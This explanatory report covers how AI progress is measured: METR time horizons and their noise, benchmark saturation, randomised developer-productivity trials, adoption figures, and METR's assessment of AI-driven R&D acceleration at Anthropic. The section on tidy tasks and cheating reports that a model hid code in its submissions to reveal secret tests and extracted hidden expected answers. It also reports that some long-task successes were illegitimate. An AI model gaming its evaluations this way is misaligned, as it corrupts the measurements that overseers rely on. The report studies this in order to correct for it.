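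### From two seconds to a working week

| Release | Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds | Under 1 second |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 9 seconds | 2 seconds |
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
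| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The 80% figure for GPT-5 appears in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the last three rows from METR's data file. Claude Opus 4.6 had more than twice the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5, but its 80% horizon was only 43% longer. Its curve is much flatter than the one in the worked example, with a slope of about 0.4.

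The figure for GPT-5 comes from METR's first collection of 170 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* uses a larger collection of 228 tasks. On it, GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer, at 3 hours 34 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 was 57% shorter. The models had not changed, so these shifts show roughly how much the choice of tasks matters.

Only rough figures exist for the models of late 2026. METR published new results on 20 November in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

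### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as one long task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows the earlier ones.

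A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time on average, but its chance of success on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. When METR looked at GPT-5's attempts on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users who know which kind of task they have can do much better than the average suggests, but those who don't know have to check the work.

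METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to it, like a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knows the code may need much less time for the same job, so a two-hour horizon covers less than two hours of that employee's normal work.

Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that they were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, their success rate did not correlate with the price of the job, even though price should be a fair guide to the hours involved. METR's researcher could not explain that result.

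Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that human time is a good guide to the difficulty of those tasks overall. But between 2 and 30 minutes, the difficulty for models hardly rises. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold improvements. The leading models' horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, so part of the growth in those years was easier to achieve than it looks on METR's chart.

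### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people successfully on just five of those. It relied on estimates for the other 26. Across all 228 tasks, 29% of the times are experts' estimates rather than measurements.

Estimates for the strongest models are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from about 5 to 61 hours, and Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". *How to game the METR plot* raised the problem in 2025, when only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for the best models, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Many of those tasks were security puzzles and machine-learning exercises, the kinds of work AI companies train models on anyway.

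In a study of its own assumptions, METR (2026) left out the publicly available tasks, and the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5, including one where success rose from 0% to 100%. Training on the public tasks would explain this, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR regards the drop mainly as a sign of how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

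A model's 50% horizon can also fall when its results improve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve assumes that a strong model almost never fails a very easy task, so a few failures on short tasks flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

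Human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its estimates within a factor of four. In noisy data, the most extreme values tend to be exaggerated, so some of the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR thinks. Correcting for this might cut the best models' horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. METR also ignores attempts in which people failed, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that accounting for them would instead lengthen horizons by 28% to 47%.

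How much this matters depends on the comparison. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the second model was obviously better. That is somewhat unfair, because both models took the same tasks, and an error in a task's length shifts both horizons in the same direction. Still, the data can't support fine rankings, only broad comparisons such as GPT-2 with Opus 4.6, whose horizons differ by a factor of more than 20,000, so that a twofold or threefold error in either one hardly affects the result.

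### Tidy tasks and cheating

METR needs tasks that a program can score, and such tasks are tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions, involve no colleagues and have a definite end. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

Any task that a program can mark can also be used for reinforcement learning, and AI companies train models on huge numbers of such tasks. A new automatically marked test is therefore likely to overestimate what models can do elsewhere, unless its tasks are more realistic than the ones the companies use.

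Some models also succeed at tasks without doing them as intended. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than from any other public model in its standard harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

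| Treatment of the attempts in which the model cheated | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR normally counts them as failures. That choice may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. Excluding them removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval for the middle figure runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, METR believed the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

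The problem affects more than one model. Metavert cites a May report in which METR judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. METR reviews suspicious attempts by hand and corrects the scores, but any cheating it misses still inflates them.

### Above 16 hours

METR has warned on its page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By Metavert's count, only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and none exceeds 30 hours. A model that solves most of the tasks could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, since there are no harder tasks for it to fail. GLUE had the same problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had already described the larger collection as nearly saturated within weeks of its release.

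Longer tasks are expensive to test, because having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. The definition of a long task also becomes less clear. Projects that take months usually require working with other people, and none of METR's tasks do. If a model were reported to have a three-year horizon, readers could not tell whether it can work alone for that long or needs regular advice from a manager.

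The November update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks avoid the bias towards work that a program can mark, but they depend on the opinions of a few judges, a problem that automatic marking was meant to remove.

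### Best performance and dependable performance

A 50% horizon describes what a model can do on a good attempt. Many jobs are worth handing over only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR can't measure horizons at that level. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none with faulty grading. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, and the formula would put every model's horizon at zero.

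*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tests reliability on questions that are easy for people. The Google researchers wrote 544 of them, starting from questions that some model had got wrong. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions at the limits of expert knowledge. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly, so by the usual scoring the test was already saturated when it was released. When the researchers gave credit for a question only if a model answered it correctly on repeated tries and in closely related versions, the average of the five fell to 86%.

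The drop from 97% to 86% under the stricter rule means that many of the errors are inconsistent. A model may answer a question correctly once, then get it wrong on another try or when the wording changes slightly. If it always failed the same 3% of questions and no others, its score would stay at 97%. Users can't anticipate inconsistent errors the way they can learn to avoid a fixed weakness.

Most of the wrong answers, 73%, came from misperceiving an image, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. This fits METR's finding that horizons are far shorter for tasks that depend on reading a screen. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the hardest tasks a model can do and hide its failures on easy ones. They built the test from questions that some model had already answered wrong, so the 86% does not measure how reliable these models are on easy questions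 in general. But the same models can write proofs and repair large programs, and ranking them by their hardest successes would not reveal these failures.

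## From test scores to useful work

A benchmark score counts the answers that a marking program accepted. It doesn't measure whether the people responsible for a project would accept the work, whether a person finishes sooner with a model, or whether an organisation produces more as a result. Good results on one of these measures don't guarantee good results on the next. Explaining a job to a model and checking the result can take longer than doing the job, and a programmer who finishes early may still have to wait a week for a colleague's approval.

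### Code that maintainers would accept

Programmers usually propose a change to a shared project as a pull request. The project's maintainers review it and either merge it into the main version or ask for corrections. METR (2026) measured how often maintainers would merge code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change.

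The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so some rejections must reflect differences in taste. METR corrected for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A raw rate of 34%, for example, becomes 50%.

Even after the correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' changes that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when graded on the maintainers' decisions than on the benchmark's tests. Some of the rejected changes were wordy or did not follow the project's standards. Others broke something elsewhere in the program or failed to fix the reported problem.

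The models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise a pull request after review, so METR doesn't treat the rejections as evidence of a limit on what the models could do. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. Newer models also fall well short of maintainers' standards on FrontierCode 2.0, but its tasks are different, so the two results can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

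### Trials of code completion

Uplift is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. To measure it, researchers have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. In a randomised trial, they do this by randomly choosing who may use AI, or for which tasks.

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server and paid them more for finishing sooner. Those with GitHub Copilot, which then only suggested code, took 71 minutes on average, and the others took 161. The Copilot group took 55.8% less time (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%), an uplift of about 2.3. Only 35 people in each group finished, and the averages leave out the rest. The task was also short and self-contained, so nobody had to understand an existing program first.

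*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials in which 4,867 developers did their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large manufacturer. Copilot users completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers invited to use Copilot signed up within two weeks, and the share rose to 42.5% only after reminders five months later. The researchers therefore had to infer the effect on users from the difference between the invited and uninvited groups. For example, if 40% of an invited group use a tool and the whole group completes 10% more work than an uninvited group, the gain among users is 25%, provided that the invitation has no effect on anyone else. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports that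 developers with AI were about 21% faster in another company trial.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite result. In this METR trial, 16 developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from open-source projects they already worked on. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, most developers used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

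Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. Peng's freelancers, by contrast, underestimated the benefit, guessing that Copilot improved their productivity by 35% when it had cut their time by more than half. So people can misjudge how much AI helps them in either direction.

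The developers had an average of five years' experience on their projects, and AI slowed them down more on more familiar tasks. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and much of what the developers knew about them was not written down where a model could read it. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues consider these likely causes of the slowdown, but the trial was too small to measure the effect of each one. Inexperience with Cursor was probably not the main cause, because developers who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount.

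### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the returning developers' time by 18% (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers' time by 4% (15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include no change.

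METR considers these figures unreliable because the study was missing some developers and tasks. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to agree to work without AI.

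Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the others, so it reduces the total from 100 hours to 60. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial will find no effect.

Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running and could not say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but bases this on conversations with them as well as the data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* gives more weight to the kinds of task and developer that were probably missing, and estimates a speedup of about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI. This is a useful check, but it can't replace data on the tasks developers held back.

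### Agents in 2026

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, a randomised trial published in July 2026, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. One group had an agent that edited their files, and the other had a chatbot that offered only short, generic pieces of code. The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. But they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, even though the agent had shown them its edits for approval.

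Both groups then had to extend their games with only the chatbot for help. The agent users did little better than the others, despite starting with more complete programs. This suggests that a fast first version can make later work slower, at least for students. The study used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, so it doesn't measure how much agents in late 2026 speed people up.

Microsoft has much more data from normal work, but it isn't randomised. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the second week of January 2026. They predicted how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the agents, based on the output of colleagues who used neither. The engineers merged 24% more than predicted over the next 16 weeks (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain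 did not clearly fade.

The engineers had chosen to use the agents, so they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. When Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the calculation with a false starting date in October 2025, they found no gain, which makes a long-standing difference less likely. This check doesn't rule out that the users happened to have more small jobs in early 2026. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. They acknowledge that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers.

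### Why the results differ

This table converts the results of the randomised trials to uplift. An uplift below 1 means AI slowed people down. The figure for the trial by Cui and colleagues assumes that pull requests stayed the same size.

| Trial | Work | Tool | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | One small new program | Code completion | 2.26 |
| Cui and colleagues, 2022–2023 | Normal work at three companies | Code completion | 1.26 |
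| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Large projects the developers knew well | Cursor with Claude | 0.84 |
| METR, from August 2025, returning developers | Their open-source projects | Newer tools, including agents | 1.22 |
| METR, from August 2025, new developers | More varied open-source projects | Newer tools, including agents | 1.04 |

The kind of task explains more of the pattern than the quality of the tools, which can't explain why the oldest tool produced the largest gain. Writing a new, self-contained program requires little knowledge of existing code, and a model has probably seen many similar programs in training. In a large project, an experienced developer may already know exactly which line to change and so gain little from asking a model. Cui et al. and Peng et al. both found larger gains for less experienced developers, which fits this explanation.

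*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 14 studies of productivity. The estimated gain from AI was 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The last two figures were not statistically different from zero. The average did not rise as the researchers added newer studies, but their search ended in 2025, so the analysis does not cover the agents of 2026.

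Better tools probably explain part of the change between METR's two trials. AI slowed down the experienced open-source programmers in the first trial but apparently sped up those who returned for the second. However, only ten of the 16 returned, and both the tasks and the pay had changed.

Studies of AI coding assistants also measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes across this research, while a typical study used about five. A tool that leads people to split their work into smaller pull requests will raise the number of pull requests even if it saves no time.

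### Faster work and more valuable work

AI also changes which tasks people take on. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about the speed and the value of their work. *METR's latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026) reports median answers of a threefold gain in speed and a gain in value of 1.4 to 2 times. These figures are self-reported. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites another self-reported estimate, a fourfold average uplift, made by Anthropic's staff in April 2026.

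Suppose a researcher uses AI to make a chart in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. If the chart was worth only two hours of the researcher's time, nobody would have made it without AI, so the real gain is one hour rather than nine, even though the work went ten times as fast. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) suggests that people often use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Engineers described 44 pieces of work they had done only because they had an agent. Of these, 23% were prototypes or experiments and 20% were internal tools.

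For the same reason, time savings on individual tasks overstate uplift. METR (2026) examined records of Claude Code use by seven of its own technical staff and estimated that the agent sped up the tasks they gave it by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The researcher considered this a soft upper bound and believed the true uplift was substantially lower.

### Adoption and two large rewrites

Nearly all professional developers now use AI. In one survey of 121,000 developers, 92.6% used AI coding tools at least once a month, according to *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. That figure includes people who only accept code suggestions. Commits on GitHub, the individual changes that programmers record, give more direct evidence of agent use. METR reported in February 2026 that Claude Code had written about 4% of them. Such counts usually depend on labels that agents leave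 in public projects, so they can miss unlabeled work.

Epoch AI examined 7,524 merged pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026 in the public code of OpenAI's Codex agent. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's output for the day would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. These times are AI estimates, and a project run by an AI company is not a typical software project.

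Two rewrites from 2026 show what agents can do under good conditions. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude translated Bun, a system for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub took about three and a half months to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer led most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or roughly 15 cents a line, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

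These projects show that people can now finish such work with agents. They can't show how much agents help on average, because nobody did the same rewrite without AI and failed attempts attract less publicity. Rewrites also suit agents unusually well, because the old program defines what the new one should do and its tests can expose mistakes. Developers of a new product have to decide what it should do. The number of lines is a poor measure of value, since a successful translation may give users much the same program as before. It will take longer to learn how easily people can maintain the new code.

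### From code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers to find out how much of the extra code reached users. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the estimated combined effect of adopting code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

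| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote about 17 times as much code but published only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human work. In a simplified version with equal weights, the output of a stage is

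Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where X is the code coming in, H is the human work of reviewing and releasing it, and ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. Their data imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ is −3. If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises Y to only 1.21. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it to just 1.26, because the human work becomes the bottleneck.

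The comparison isn't randomised, and a developer may adopt an agent just as a busy project begins, which could inflate all the figures. Demirer and colleagues tried to limit this bias by matching on recent activity, and it doesn't easily explain why the gains shrink at each stage. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes records from 22,000 developers that also point to a bottleneck after the code is written. Individual developers' output grew, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster.

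More software doesn't necessarily mean more use. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new applications had risen sharply since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but less or hardly at all in two other marketplaces. They also found that total use of new applications during their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. Both explanations fit the data.

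### Business use, profit and jobs

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it daily.

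In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, the same share as before. This is higher than the Census Bureau's figure for use of any kind, so the two surveys must cover different sorts of companies. The share can stay flat while the effect grows, because a company whose gain rises from 1% of profit to 5% counts the same in both years. Still, a large new effect on profit across many companies would probably have raised the share.

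The effect on jobs is harder to identify. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026). Press coverage links the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs. But enrolment depends on what students expect, so news about AI could reduce it even if employers were still hiring. Companies also hire fewer people for reasons other than AI, such as high interest rates or earlier overexpansion.

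### What the gap means

Faulty tests account for part of the gap between benchmark scores and output. METR's maintainers rejected code that had passed the tests. OpenAI notes that tests can also reject correct solutions, so replacing faulty tests could raise some scores and lower others. Faulty tests would not explain why the output of people who already use AI grows so much less than the amount of code they write.

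Slow adoption is a better explanation for the economy as a whole, where most businesses don't yet use AI. Even inside Microsoft, agents seemed to spread from colleague to colleague. When more than a quarter of an engineer's wider group used Copilot CLI, the odds that the engineer would try it were about three times as high as when nobody in the group did. This may be because similar engineers work together, but if people do learn these tools from one another, adoption will take time even where access is free.

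Among software developers, low adoption can't be the main explanation, because nearly all of them use AI and the developers in Demirer's study had already adopted it. Their releases rose by only 30%, which suggests that much of the remaining work is still hard to hand over to AI. Someone has to decide what to build, check that it works and take responsibility for releasing it. Companies may be able to reorganise some of this work around agents, so the same models could add more than the 30% measured under working practices up to early 2026.

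## How fast progress has been, and whether it has sped up

The pace of AI progress depends on the measure, the dates and the scale used. In an invented example, a company releases three models, each a year after the last, and their 50% time horizon grows from one hour to 16 hours.

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in hours | 1 | 4 | 16 | 3, then 12 |
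| Doublings since model 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2, then 2 |
| Success on two-hour tasks | 33% | 67% | 89% | 34 points, then 22 |

For the same models, progress speeds up when measured in hours, stays steady in doublings and slows down in test scores. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI capability has this problem. One point on a benchmark may stand for a small improvement or a huge one, whereas a degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the scale. Scores can therefore rank models fairly well without showing how far apart they are. This is a good objection to claims about the speed of AI progress in general, but claims about a particular quantity can still be tested, such as whether time horizons now double faster than they used to.

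### METR's doubling times

A quantity that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) a year. The table converts METR's published doubling times for its old and new task collections into yearly growth factors, with confidence intervals where METR gives them.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold, 3.6-fold |
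| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 4.6-fold, 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold, 17-fold |

The starting date affects the estimated growth rate more than the choice of tasks does. In two years, a time horizon that grows 3.6-fold a year becomes 13 times as long, while one that grows 17-fold a year becomes about 300 times as long. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so both trends from 2019 use the old results for those models.

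A short trend is sensitive to its first few points. METR's new tasks lowered its estimates for GPT-4 and raised its estimate for GPT-5, which made the trend since 2023 steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which would explain part of the change.

Even so, the new tasks provide some evidence of a speed-up. Their interval for models since 2023 ends at 161 days and their interval for the whole period starts at 162, so the two do not quite overlap. On the old tasks, they overlap considerably. The intervals account for chance in the tasks and the models' attempts, but not for the freedom to pick a starting date after seeing the results. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis also suggests that part of the growth between 2023 and early 2025 was easier to achieve than it looks.

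Comparisons of two models are even less reliable. Between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the 50% horizon had a doubling time of two months, and the 80% horizon had a doubling time of five months. Extending the comparison to Claude Mythos Preview in April gives a doubling time of about ten weeks for both horizons.

In March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted its time-horizon data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, on which the doubling time keeps shrinking. But most of the evidence for a speed-up has appeared since then. In 2026, time-horizon measurements still could not establish whether progress had sped up, because the best models had reached the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

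### Epoch AI's index since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such ceiling, because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks. Each additional point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, so a steady rise in points resembles a steady doubling time. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. Reasoning models may explain the change, but o1-preview, an early one, did not come out until that September, so either something else started the change or the estimated date is imprecise.

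In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so at that rate the best score would have reached about 168 by November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 instead scored 174, five points above the record GPT-6 Astra set in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2 a week later. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the index rose by about 19 points a year. That is faster than the trend, but two models are too few to tell whether the trend has changed.

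*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

Revenue measures pace without depending on tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in part of 2026. Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased.

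The total can accelerate in this way even if no company's growth does. Suppose one company has revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has revenue of 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. A chart of the best model from any company can likewise bend upwards when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

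### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI might also speed up its own development by helping researchers find better methods. METR investigated this inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

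Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR states in the report that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic says it did this to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimates of how fast scores have risen since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025:

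| Basis of the estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

An estimate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at the earlier rate. That rate was already fast, since the earlier period began at about the time the Epoch index sped up.

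METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its scores would be a better guide to real progress. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

A single jump can look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another 10. The index then rises 24 points that year, or 1.7 times the old rate, but only 14 points the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos. The scores of unreleased models make that reading less plausible, and including the latest ones raised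 the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders cannot check those scores, and METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

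The 80% is much less certain than the 1.9. In an earlier note, METR (2026) explains that isolating AI's share also requires estimating the contributions of human researchers and training compute. METR's reasons for its guess are redacted, so readers have to trust its judgement. That judgement deserves some weight because METR was free to say that Anthropic had withheld the evidence.

The difference between a speedup of 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher value plausible.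 METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

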